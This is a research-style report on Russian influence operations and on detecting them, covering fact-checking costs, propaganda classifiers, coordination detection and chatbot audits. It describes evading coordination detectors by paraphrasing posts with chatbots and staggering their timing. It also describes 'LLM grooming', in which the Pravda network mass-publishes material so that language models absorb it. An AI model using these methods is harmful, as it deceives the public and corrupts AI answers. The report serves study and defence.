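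The volume has since grown. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a 2025 summary of the third investigation in the series, reports over 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024. The fakes impersonated more than 180 people and institutions. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that most of them were made with AI tools, many of them free. The EU's diplomatic service estimates that the operators produced over 700 videos in 2025, and as many as 20 on the busiest day.

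### What a fake costs each side

Rough arithmetic shows when these fakes are worth their makers' time. The assumptions are that an operator needs one hour to make a video and two hours to post it and send the replies, that a debunk takes four hours, and that there are three articles per fake. A hundred replies at 45-second intervals take an hour and a quarter. Four hours for a debunk is towards the low end of the several hours or days that Guo and colleagues give for a claim. Atanasova and colleagues found five articles per fake in their sample, but their guess for the whole collection of about 250 fakes works out at two or three.

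The table applies these assumptions to 700 videos in a year. The last two columns show how many hours the fact-checkers spend for each hour the operators spend. The first of these columns assumes the operators spend three hours on each fake, and the second assumes one hour, as if they had automated most of the posting.

| How fact-checkers respond | Their hours per year | Ratio at 3 hours per fake | Ratio at 1 hour per fake |
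|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations each write a debunk | 8,400 | 4 | 12 |
| One organisation writes it and the others reuse it | 2,800 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Someone recognises the campaign and logs the fake in 15 minutes | 175 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

In the first row, a little over one full-time operator makes enough work for about five fact-checkers. That is an upper estimate, because many fakes drew no articles and a news story about someone else's debunk takes less than four hours to write. The load would still be heavy. Three articles on each of 58 videos a month makes about 175 articles, more than the 148 fact-checks about Ukraine that 34 European organisations together published in June 2024, according to EDMO's *Post-election disinformation suggests election rigging in June* (2024).

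How fact-checkers handle a fake matters more than how little it took to make. Automating the posting triples the operators' advantage, and sharing debunks cancels that increase. Recognising a fake as part of the campaign gives fact-checkers the advantage, at least for fakes that don't need an article. Software could do much of this recognising without judging the claim, because the operators keep reusing the same logos, synthetic voices and networks of accounts.

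The 15-minute figure depends on the operators keeping their habits and fact-checkers sharing what they receive. Atanasova and colleagues could see the size of the email campaign only because about twenty organisations shared the emails they had received. To any one organisation, an email from a seemingly worried reader asking about a video looked like the requests it normally answers.

### Publish or stay silent

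Researchers who follow Overload disagree about whether it is worse to publish a debunk, which shows the fake to people who haven't seen it, or only to log the fake, which leaves people who have seen it without a correction.

In *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), the London-based Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) argues for restraint in reporting on the campaign. It examined roughly 300 accounts that the campaign ran on X, TikTok and Bluesky between April and June 2025. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and the other two platforms had removed over 90%. The remaining posts showed little sign of real engagement. All the reposts of one item on X came within a minute, and some TikTok accounts had more likes than views. ISD concludes that researchers and the media should keep watching the campaign but report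 on it only if a fake goes viral, the tactics change, or a large body of data would help platforms find the material. Regular coverage of a campaign with few real viewers makes it look more powerful than it is and introduces its stories to new people.

CheckFirst sees the same danger but recommends a different response, asking journalists not to report a fake without explaining the campaign it belongs to. Readers then learn both that the BBC didn't make a particular video and that somebody is producing fake BBC videos in bulk. That should help them recognize the next fake, though it might also make them doubt genuine BBC videos. Joseph Bodnar of ISD warns in Citydesk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) that people who have been fooled by a video with an outlet's logo are more likely to doubt the next video they see from that outlet.

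The evidence that fact-checks amplify fakes is thin. Atanasova and colleagues counted the articles but not their readers. They also rely on the illusory truth effect, which concerns repeated statements in general, whereas a debunk repeats a statement along with a refutation. ISD's figures show that the campaign's own posts reached few people, but not how many people learned of a fake from a fact-checker. The CORRECTIV exchange shows that the sender wanted publicity, but not that the publicity worked.

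Fact-checkers who answer only the fakes that go viral are probably using their time well, but they will usually be late. In early 2025 a video with the logo of the entertainment channel E! News claimed that USAID, the American aid agency, had paid Hollywood stars to visit Ukraine. ISD's *Stolen voices* found little engagement with the campaign's posts that quarter, except for this one, which had over four million views. It would have met ISD's test for coverage only after people had seen it. By then, if it spread like the tweets that Shahi and Mejova studied, most of the sharing would have been over.

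Tools that answer only when somebody asks reduce the risk that a debunk will spread the fake. A person who sends a video to StopFake's bot or to Perevirka has already seen it, so a reply can't spread it any further. A short, unpromoted archive page serves the same purpose for people who search. It also helps automated systems, which may find only the sites that spread a fake if every reputable organisation stays silent about it. Fact-checkers can therefore keep a complete archive while showing restraint on social media, although a reporter or a propagandist can always pick up an archived page and give it a larger audience.

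### Staged stories and invented outlets

Storm-1516, a campaign named by Microsoft, gives a story a witness and a source and tries to get it into ordinary political argument before anyone investigates. Its operators do not ask fact-checkers for anything.

In August 2023 a supposed journalist named Mohammed Al-Alawi claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a property in an Egyptian seaside resort for five million dollars. In December a man presented as his brother accused the Ukrainian secret services of murdering Al-Alawi over the claim. Egyptian newspapers printed the story, probably for money, and Egypt's interior ministry denied it. VIGINUM describes the case in a May 2025 report published by its parent body, the French defence and security secretariat SGDSN. The report attributes 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025 to Storm-1516. Of these, 35 targeted Ukraine and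 most of the others targeted Western politicians and elections. VIGINUM found that people close to the Russian government were involved, among them John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia.

In 45 of the 77 operations, the story first appeared on a disposable social media account, often one posing as a whistleblower. More than half probably used amateur actors, either to provide a voice or to appear in a staged scene. One woman posed as an employee of Cartier in New York and claimed that Olena Zelenska had spent over a million dollars there. Fact-checkers identified her as a student who had lived in St Petersburg. After the first post, paid articles in foreign media and invented news sites repeat the story, and pro-Russian accounts point to them.

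The method seems well suited to defeating software that counts sources. A search for the Egyptian villa would have found a named journalist, a video and several newspaper reports, with nothing to show that they all came from the same place. Refuting the story means showing that the journalist doesn't exist, which takes longer than looking up a page. By February 2024 the operators had already begun using AI tools to create faces for their whistleblowers, so they could keep inventing new journalists.

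Fourteen of the operations told the same basic story, that Zelensky and his circle were spending Western aid on themselves. The alleged purchases included yachts worth 75 million dollars, a casino in Cyprus and Hitler's mountain retreat. Fourteen correct debunks would show that he had bought none of these things, but a reader who had seen all the claims might still feel that the story must be partly true. A program that recognised the narrative could warn that a new claim resembles fourteen fabrications. The resemblance would be a good reason for suspicion but would not refute the claim, and a genuine corruption story about someone close to Zelensky would trigger the same warning.

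The EU's diplomatic service regards Storm-1516 as the only campaign it followed in 2025 that generated real engagement and entered authentic public debate. The campaign nearly doubled its output, relied more on contracted influencers, and put up 453 websites in five networks, aimed at German, French, American, Moldovan and general audiences. A typical item had between 5,000 and four million views, a range too wide to show much about how the usual item performed. Elsewhere in the same report, the service describes the campaign's AI-generated videos as easy to spot and low in impact. The most likely explanation is that most items fail and a few do very well.

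### How many people the campaigns reach

The EU report counts 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025, 112 of them aimed at Ukraine. It attributes 29% to Russia and 6% to China, and leaves the rest unattributed. AI tools were used in 147 incidents (27%), up from 41 the year before. These figures measure activity rather than reach. The EEAS mostly agrees with the sceptics about reach, and says that most operations fail to generate meaningful engagement. Accounts on X inflated the view counts of Doppelganger's posts, which drew no authentic response. These findings deserve some weight because they come from a body whose job is to warn about such campaigns.

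The sceptics also explain that campaigns with so few real readers continue because whoever pays for them sees reports rather than the readers themselves. The EU's investigators found one network of X accounts that boosted posts for both Overload and Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, and concluded that the accounts were probably for hire and worked from a list of posts. Views from such accounts persuade no voters, but they look good in a report to a client, and a debunk in a well-known newspaper would look even better.

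Evidence about such reports came in October 2026, when OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, and described them in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. The Russian operators, who mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports for an unidentified superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In the reports, the operators said that news outlets had picked up their stories, but they had good reason to exaggerate their success to a superior.

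In this case, though, OpenAI found some truth in the boasting. Stories placed in established media seemed to have reached a wider audience than campaigns built on fake social media accounts (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on its scale of impact, the first time it had disrupted one at that level. The French agency had already disagreed with the sceptics in May 2025, saying that Russian operations had matured and often achieved notable results (Cimpanu, 2025, *France says Russian influence operations are getting better, achieving results*).

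Much of this disagreement is about which campaigns to count. Overload and Doppelganger publish a great deal on fake accounts and cloned sites, where researchers can easily find it but it rarely reaches anyone. Storm-1516 and the Latin American operation focus on getting real people to repeat a story. Researchers can also monitor some platforms more easily than others. The EEAS reports that 88% of the material it recorded was on X, and gives easier access to data as one reason. Nobody has comparable figures for private groups on messaging apps. All the figures here count views, posts or articles, so they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

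The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, and were more active after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). In an opinion article by an invented journalist, the byline may be the only false statement.

A Russian influence operation used a fake persona called Mia Clark to control a Social Research Center, which said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited researchers in the region who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the center published seemed to be their original research. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, which a fact-checker could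 examine in the usual way. The research would have passed a check of its claims, because the people who wrote it were working in good faith. Only an investigation of who ran the center could have exposed it, and OpenAI had the advantage of seeing the operators' own reports.

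## 2023 to 2026: detecting propaganda and coordination instead of false claims

Checking claims is of little use against honest research with a hidden sponsor, or against a word such as "denazify". Software can analyse such material without checking whether it is true. Some programs label manipulation techniques, such as emotive wording or appeals to fear, and others recognise support for a particular narrative. Coordination detectors look for accounts that act together, whatever they post.

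### Vocabulary and techniques

In *Automated multilingual detection of Pro-Kremlin propaganda in newspapers and Telegram posts* (2023), Veronika Solopova and three colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise pro-Kremlin texts, using material from the start of the full-scale invasion. They found that pro-Kremlin sources were fairly neutral on the surface but changed the vocabulary to redefine important political ideas. "Special military operation" is the best-known example.

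A classifier that relies on vocabulary goes out of date when the subjects change. In a follow-up paper the same year, Solopova, Benzmüller and Landgraf ran the classifiers on texts from 2023 and traced their worse performance to changes in the narratives.

Manipulation techniques should change more slowly than the subjects they are used on. *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes a contest to recognise these techniques in 9,557 Ukrainian- or Russian-language posts from Ukrainian news and political channels on Telegram. Media experts had labelled each post with any of ten techniques and marked the manipulative passages.

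The table uses the per-technique results that *Hidden Persuasion* (Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych, 2025) reports for the team that came second in labelling techniques. For comparison, the last column gives the F1 score of a program that flagged every post.

| Technique | What the writer does | Posts with it | F1 of the second-placed system | F1 from flagging every post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Picks words that provoke strong emotion | 4,932 | 78 | 68 |
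| Cherry picking | Gives only the facts that suit the argument | 1,280 | 47 | 24 |
| Glittering generalities | Uses vague words that everyone approves of | 1,206 | 64 | 22 |
| Cliché | Uses a stock phrase to close off discussion | 1,158 | 33 | 22 |
| Euphoria | Plays up good news to raise morale | 1,157 | 55 | 22 |
| Fear, uncertainty and doubt | Unsettles readers without making a clear case | 961 | 53 | 18 |
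| Appeal to fear | Warns of a threat to win support | 750 | 45 | 15 |
| Whataboutism | Answers criticism by pointing to someone else's faults | 393 | 30 | 8 |
| Bandwagon | Says that everybody already agrees | 393 | 22 | 8 |
| Straw man | Misstates an opponent's view in order to attack it | 345 | 29 | 7 |

The winning team reached a macro F1 of 49 for identifying techniques, compared with about 21 for flagging everything, and an F1 of 64 for marking the passages. So the programs learned something about every technique, but they missed or misjudged most cases of the rarer ones. Much of what they learned was fairly simple. Akhynko and colleagues scored 41 with a small program that used features such as word and question mark counts and similarity to known manipulative phrases. Their full system, which added a fine-tuned language model, scored 45.

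These scores may overstate how well the systems work, because the organisers divided the posts between training and testing without regard to date or channel. A system could be tested on posts from the same channel, about the same event, as posts it had trained on. Kyslyi and colleagues recommend that future contests use older posts for training and newer posts from other channels for testing.

Labelling the manipulation techniques in a post doesn't show whether the post is true. "Russian soldiers slaughtered civilians in Bucha" is true and uses loaded language, while "Defence ministry reports capture of town" uses no technique on the list but may help to spread a false claim. The experts found manipulation in 62% of the Ukrainian-language posts and 76% of the Russian-language ones, so a technique detector would flag most of what people in Ukraine read on these channels, whichever side the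 posts favoured. Texty.org.ua, the Ukrainian outlet that created the dataset, had also asked journalists, editors and analysts to consider which manipulations might be acceptable during active fighting. The labels therefore include a judgement about wartime ethics that readers elsewhere might not share.

### How far annotators agree

Kyslyi and colleagues do not report how often the experts agreed. Other researchers measure agreement with statistics such as kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Two native speakers labelled 200 Ukrainian wartime memes for *UkrMeme* (2026). Their kappa was 0.78 on whether a meme was free of propaganda techniques, but only about 0.51 for smears and appeals to fear, the techniques they agreed on most. *ProBel* (2026) reports about 0.54 on a similar measure for marked passages in Arabic and English texts,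 even though that measure compares each annotator with the final labels rather than with another annotator.

Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, tested how much the choice of labels matters by labelling English tweets from the start of the full-scale invasion under two schemes. One scheme names techniques, and the other names the writer's aims, such as shifting blame or confusing the reader. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for techniques and 0.31 for aims. On one tweet, two annotators chose shifting blame, two chose distorting reality and three chose delegitimising an opponent. All three can be right, since a writer can have several aims at once.

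The researchers then tested four language models, first without extra training and then after fine-tuning on 210 labelled tweets. They grouped each scheme's labels into six broad categories, one of them for tweets without propaganda. The best macro F1 after fine-tuning was 56 for techniques and 54 for aims, a difference too small to be reliable with 200 test tweets. When the Chinese model Qwen3 had to name a specific technique or aim before choosing the broad category, its score rose from 45 to 56 on techniques but fell from 54 to 43 on aims. With so few tweets and a single split into training and test data, these results can only suggest which methods deserve a larger test.

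Before fine-tuning, all four models tended to treat a tweet as propaganda if it was about the war and contained words such as "Nazi" or "genocide", even when the writer was reporting or criticising what somebody else had said. Fine-tuning removed much of this error, and most of the remaining mistakes were on highly polarised tweets.

### Supporting a narrative or only discussing it

Narrative detectors compare a text with a list of known storylines. In *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels*, Vistak, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) applied VoxCheck's Propaganda Diary to Telegram messages published between December 2024 and February 2026. The Diary sorts pro-Russian disinformation from 2022 and 2023 into 26 narratives and 360 more specific versions of them.

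Three annotators labeled 412 of the messages. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 on whether a message contained a narrative and 0.63 on which narrative it contained. They also added 20 specific storylines that were missing from the diary, grouped into six new narratives. A detector that used only the original list would have had no label for these.

The simplest method compared each message's meaning with the description of each narrative, and it scored an F1 between 37 and 51 at detecting whether a message contained one of the narratives. Vistak and colleagues explain that a post often implies a narrative without resembling its description. For example, a reader has to know the political background to see that an anecdote about a draft officer supports the narrative that Ukraine's authorities are corrupt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a few labelled examples with explanations, scored 82.

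Most of the 98 channels in that study were popular Ukrainian news channels or appeared on a Ukrainian list of unreliable or suspicious channels. Posts on partisan channels usually endorse the narratives they raise, but elsewhere people also raise narratives to analyse, mock or refute them.

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can tell the difference. They chose twenty pro-Kremlin narratives and turned each into a yes/no question, such as whether sanctions against Russia mainly harm the EU. They also wrote two search queries for each narrative, one neutral and one worded like the propaganda, and translated the queries into nine languages. On 29 and 30 January 2024, programs that imitated human browsing sent the queries to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo from six regions of the world.

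The team sampled 2,700 of the results, 15 for each narrative in each language, and kept the 2,183 pages that annotators could read and judge. A page supports a narrative if it clearly answers yes to the question. Quoting Russian officials without context or counterargument counts as support, but rebutting the narrative or presenting both sides without a conclusion does not.

Of the 2,183 pages, 388 (18%) supported the narrative. The share was 36% in Russian, 20% in English, 15% in Ukrainian and 8% in Hindi. By source, it was 3% for Wikipedia and international organisations, about 20% for news and government pages, and 25% for blogs. An ordinary user would probably see fewer such pages, because every query was about a propaganda subject and about half were worded to favour the narrative.

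A supporting page also isn't necessarily false or Russian. One of the questions is whether European foreign policy has moral double standards, and many people with no sympathy for the Kremlin would say yes. The supporting pages included a commentary in the German daily taz arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and were hurting Europe instead. Someone may reach that conclusion independently, and it may be partly right.

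This is why blocklists of propaganda sites worked badly. Tonneau and colleagues merged four public lists and labelled every page from a listed site as supporting the narrative. That method found only 35% of the supporting pages, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. Most of the pages it missed were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations and fact-checkers. The lists are based on the publisher, like the labels in several datasets for training claim checkers.

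Language models that read the pages did better. GPT-5.4, the strongest of those tested, reached an F1 of 71 on English translations (73% precision, 69% recall) and 73 on the original texts. The smaller GPT-5-nano scored 70, with higher recall (76%) but lower precision (65%), because it often classified pages about the subject as being in favour. Classifiers trained on the labels, which had only 388 positive examples and read only the start of each page, scored between 47 and 51.

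Like the smaller models, the human annotators usually erred by mistaking discussion of a claim for endorsement. When two annotators disagreed and a third decided, the third chose "does not support" in 62% of cases. Agreement among the annotators was 0.54, on a scale like kappa's. They disagreed on 25% of the pages about whether Russia's economy could prosper despite sanctions, but only 5% of those about whether Ukraine's army has a Nazi ideology. Newer models would probably score higher than GPT-5.4, but nobody can measure accuracy precisely against labels that people dispute this often.

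### Why most alarms can be wrong

About 68% of the posts in the Telegram contest were manipulative, and 18% of the pages in SWARM supported a narrative. Both collections concentrate on places where propaganda is common. Propaganda would make up a much smaller share of the posts on a whole platform, so a program with the same error rates would raise a larger proportion of false alarms there.

Suppose that 2% of posts are propaganda, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 posts, 200 are propaganda, and the detector catches 180. Of the other 9,800, it flags 490. That makes 670 flagged posts, and only 180 of them, about 27%, are propaganda. The same detector looks far better or far worse when the share of propaganda changes:

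| Share of posts that are propaganda | Caught, per 10,000 posts | False alarms | Share of flagged posts that are propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 6,120 | 160 | 97% |
| 18% | 1,620 | 410 | 80% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3% |

The error rates in this example are realistic, or even generous. GPT-5.4's precision and recall on the SWARM pages imply that it caught 69% of the pages that supported a narrative and wrongly flagged about 99 of the 1,795 that did not, or 5.5%. At those rates, if only 2% of pages supported a narrative, about one in five of its alarms would be right. For half to be right, a detector that caught 90% of the supporting pages would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1.8% of the others.

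The detector in the example might still be useful to a fact-checker. Reading 670 posts instead of 10,000 saves most of a day's work, though it misses 20 propaganda posts. But a platform that automatically deleted everything flagged would remove 490 legitimate posts along with 180 propaganda posts. Many of the 490 would probably come from people who write about the same subjects, including journalists reporting a Russian official's words and fact-checkers who repeat a narrative to refute it.

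### Finding accounts that act together

Coordination detectors look for behaviour such as accounts publishing the same items, minute by minute, for weeks. Someone who opposes a narrative may quote it, but is unlikely to match its supporters' posts this closely. The detectors start from what *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) calls a co-action, in which two accounts do the same thing to the same target, such as reposting one video. The accounts need not follow or mention each other.

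The usual method links every pair of accounts that posted the same item within a short interval, weights each link by how many items the pair had in common, and extracts groups whose members have strong links to one another. The table shows an invented example with five channels, where each number is how many minutes after noon a channel posted an item.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
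| Invented villa story | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 50 |
| Forged newspaper article | 20 | 21 | 20 | – | – |
| Staged video | 40 | 41 | – | 90 | – |
| News of a missile strike | 60 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 62 |

With an interval of five minutes, A and B have a link of weight 4, because they posted all four items almost together. A and C have a link of weight 3, as do B and C. The other seven pairs share only the missile strike, which everybody posted at the same time because it had just happened, so their links have weight 1. If the analyst removes links below 2, only A, B and C remain linked.

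With an interval of an hour, E's late post of the villa story strengthens its links to A, B and C, and D's late post of the video strengthens its links to A and B. All five channels now form one group, although D and E may only have come across a fake that was already circulating. A shorter interval would have kept D and E out of the group, but it would also miss a campaign whose operators wait longer between posts.

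Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, measured this trade-off on 14 known campaigns, using intervals from ten seconds to a day. They divided time into windows and used the Louvain algorithm, a standard way to split a network into groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. At the shortest intervals, the groups often consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts. Such groups appeared in more than 80% of the windows for some campaigns, but hardly ever for two others, labelled Armenia and Venezuela, because their operators rarely posted at about the same time. Longer windows revealed slower campaigns but mixed in more ordinary users, and no interval suited all 14 campaigns.

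Popular material causes another kind of false link. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) recommends giving less weight to items that many accounts share, since many people may mention the same celebrity without coordinating. Busy accounts also have more in common simply because they publish more. One solution is to divide the number of shared items by the square root of the product of the two accounts' total posts. If A and B published ten posts each and shared four items, their link is 4 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.4. Two news agencies that published 300 posts each and shared 12 items would have a link of 12 ÷ √(300 × 300) = 0.04. The agencies' link is three times as strong as A and B's by raw count, but a tenth as strong after the correction.

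Vistak and colleagues applied similar methods to the Telegram channels they studied, though they did not require posts to be close in time. Of the 3,016 forwards they traced back to channels that regularly carried pro-Russian narratives, 612 came from the channel of the state agency RIA Novosti. Only 121 of 34,967 forwards passed between those channels and the others. But people on Telegram also copy text without forwarding it, and a search for near-identical messages found 1,078 cases of copying between the two groups. In 822 of them, the channel that regularly carried pro-Russian narratives published second. Propaganda channels evidently reuse a good deal of ordinary news, so two channels that publish the same text may have different purposes.

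Protesters, charities and football fans all arrange to post the same thing at the same time, and fact-checkers who promote one another's debunks would form a dense group, so coordination is not evidence of bad faith. The method also does not help against a campaign that recruits strangers. It would easily find the accounts behind Operation Overload, whose reposts on X came within a minute of each other, but the influencers whom Storm-1516 pays to retell a story in their own words would be much harder to find.

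### Planting campaigns to test the detectors

Researchers seldom know for certain which accounts belong to a campaign. They usually rely on lists of accounts that platforms have removed, which over-represent the kinds of campaign platforms already know how to find. Telegram publishes no such lists. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) invented the campaigns themselves, so they knew which accounts belonged to each one.

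The researchers collected about 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels published between March and August 2025, a period that included the June war between Israel and Iran. Then they created groups of five to twenty fake channels. For each one, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus up to four posts a day that pushed an invented story, such as one about a fictitious relief group diverting aid. The researchers added the fake channels to the collected data, without posting anything on Telegram, and ran five kinds of detector on the mixture.

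Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score about 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The detector for identical text scored 100% when the channels copied one another, but between 36% and 53% when a language model reworded each post. The detector for synchronised posting scored at least 95% when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, but between 42% and 54% when they spread the posts over six hours. An operator can therefore evade both at almost no cost by rewording posts with a chatbot and spreading them over several hours.

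A fifth detector compared the meaning of posts across English and Russian. It scored 100% on every campaign that pushed its story four times a day, including those that paraphrased, translated or staggered their posts. When each channel pushed a vaguer story only once a day, it scored 94% for paraphrased posts and 87% for posts in each channel's own voice. In both of these cases, though, on average no more than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

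The low base rate explains the difference. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels in the hardest case, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the roughly 195 ordinary ones, which means about 32 false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 27% of those close to Iran's position, 16% of pro-Russian ones, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording, wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the June war. Channels that relay the same agencies resemble one another and therefore resemble a campaign. In an earlier study of international news outlets, *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026), simultaneous, near-identical posts were rare and came mainly with breaking news, so mainstream outlets may be less at risk of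 false alarms than aggregators.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulation of Telegram, where a language model played 100 real channels and 20 state-run channels replayed their actual posts. The simulation followed daily changes in attention to the conflict fairly well. But on the first day of the June war, posts about the conflict roughly doubled or tripled in the simulation, while in reality they increased more than tenfold. Half of the simulated posts concerned the conflict, twice the real share.

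Every detector failed in the simulation. The one that compares meaning scored about 60%, and it had to flag more than half of the ordinary channels to catch most of a campaign. All the channels used the same language model to react to the same news, so their posts were about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels' posts, by the detector's measure, and a planted campaign could not stand out. This result is weak evidence about today's Telegram, but it suggests that campaigns could become harder to detect if more people let the same few chatbots write their posts.

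In some runs, the researchers let simulated channels follow the campaign's channels. Between 10 and 15 of these followers began publishing the invented stories in their own words, and the detectors flagged many of them as members of the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that comparing content can't distinguish a campaign's own channels from those it has persuaded. An investigator would also need to know how old each account is and which one published the story first.

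## 2023 to 2025: chatbots as fact-checkers, and the first evidence that propaganda reached them

Coordination detectors are tools for analysts, but ordinary readers can ask a chatbot whether a claim about the war is true. It answers within seconds, whereas human fact-checkers often need days. Andreyeva's *Taming the Machines* cites a Pew survey from August 2025 in which about one in ten Americans said they got news from chatbots. Others read similar answers in the AI summaries that Google places above its search results.

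When a chatbot answers "Did Zelensky buy yachts with Western aid?", it carries out every step of a fact-check at once, and no editor sees the answer before the user does.

### Two routes into an answer

Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers through the model's training text or through the web pages the chatbot finds when it searches.

Developers train a model on a huge amount of text. Smaller developers in particular rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that releases about two billion pages a month. The model retains what it learned in training, and nobody can simply delete one article from it afterwards. The training data contains nothing about events after the date when collection stopped, known as the model's cut-off.

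Web search works much faster. A false story published in the morning can appear in a chatbot's answer by the afternoon. The developer can also fix this quickly by blocking the site, if somebody has identified it.

### The Pravda network

Most of the worry about both routes concerns the Pravda network, the websites that also help to spread Operation Overload's fakes. *Portal Kombat* (2024), published that February by the French agency VIGINUM, exposed the network and identified at least 193 sites that shared technical features and a design. Of these, 147 belonged to a group that dated back to 2013 and carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian audiences, much of it harmless reports on sport and festivals. Another 41, registered in 2022, targeted Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns such as Kherson and Mariupol. The last five began publishing in June 2023 in French, German, Polish, Spanish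 and English, under names that included "pravda", the Russian word for "truth".

Software filled the sites with posts copied from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translated them badly enough that the French site called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "the Column". The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months but averaged only 31,000 visits each in November 2023. VIGINUM later traced the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

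The Pravda network kept growing after it was exposed. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reported a significant expansion within weeks of the exposure. A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 distinct sites under 182 addresses. Some targeted countries, others targeted speakers of languages such as Basque and Serbian, and a few covered subjects such as NATO or Emmanuel Macron. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported that the network targeted more than 80 countries and regions.

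The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is a rough estimate. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours, an average of 213 each, and scaled this up to 97 sites and a full year. More than half of the counted articles came from the Serbian-language site. The true total is probably higher, because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, nevertheless gives 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024 (Sadeghi and Blachez 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

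Hardly anyone reads the sites. The American one had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, and their pages often failed to scroll. The American Sunlight Project concluded that their most likely audience was software, and used the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb it. It suggested that the operators may also want to saturate the web so that people keep coming across the stories, or to make one story seem to come from many sources, and that these motives could apply at the same time.

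The evidence that these sites were meant for machines is circumstantial. A contractor whose client counts articles instead of readers might build much the same network, and these operators had been running similar news sites since 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. The best evidence of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, the former police officer involved in Storm-1516, who told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Storm-1516 is a separate operation, and Dougan may have been advertising his own work.

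The network's material can reach chatbots through Wikipedia by both routes, because developers train models on Wikipedia and chatbots cite it. DFRLab, working with CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, with 922 of the links in Russian and 580 in Ukrainian. Many of the links may be innocuous. Editors linked most often to a Crimean site from the network's older group, and an article about a regional election could cite such a site just for the result.

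### What the first audits asked and counted

In a chatbot audit, auditors ask chatbots a set of questions and count how often the answers repeat, correct or cite propaganda. Newer models have since replaced those tested between 2023 and 2025, so the percentages below do not show how today's chatbots perform.

In *Stochastic lies* (2024), Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues tested three chatbots that could search the web: Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Perplexity. In October 2023, four people each typed the same 28 English questions into every chatbot, producing 336 answers. The questions covered common Kremlin themes, such as whether Nazis ruled Ukraine and who was responsible for MH17. Three of the researchers had agreed on the correct answers. Two coders then marked each chatbot answer as a full match, a partial match or no match.

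Bard fully matched the expected answers 73% of the time, Perplexity 64% and Bing Chat 56%. The rest includes partial matches and a few cases where the chatbot didn't answer, so the researchers are too harsh when they describe it as essentially propagating false information. It also includes answers about how many Russian soldiers had died, a number that was still unsettled. The researchers accepted figures from 120,000 to 240,000, a range based partly on Ukrainian claims, while the chatbots gave figures from 34,000 to 300,000. The chatbots did well on better-documented subjects, and all three consistently rejected the claims that Ukraine had invented the Bucha massacre or developed biological weapons to attack Russia.

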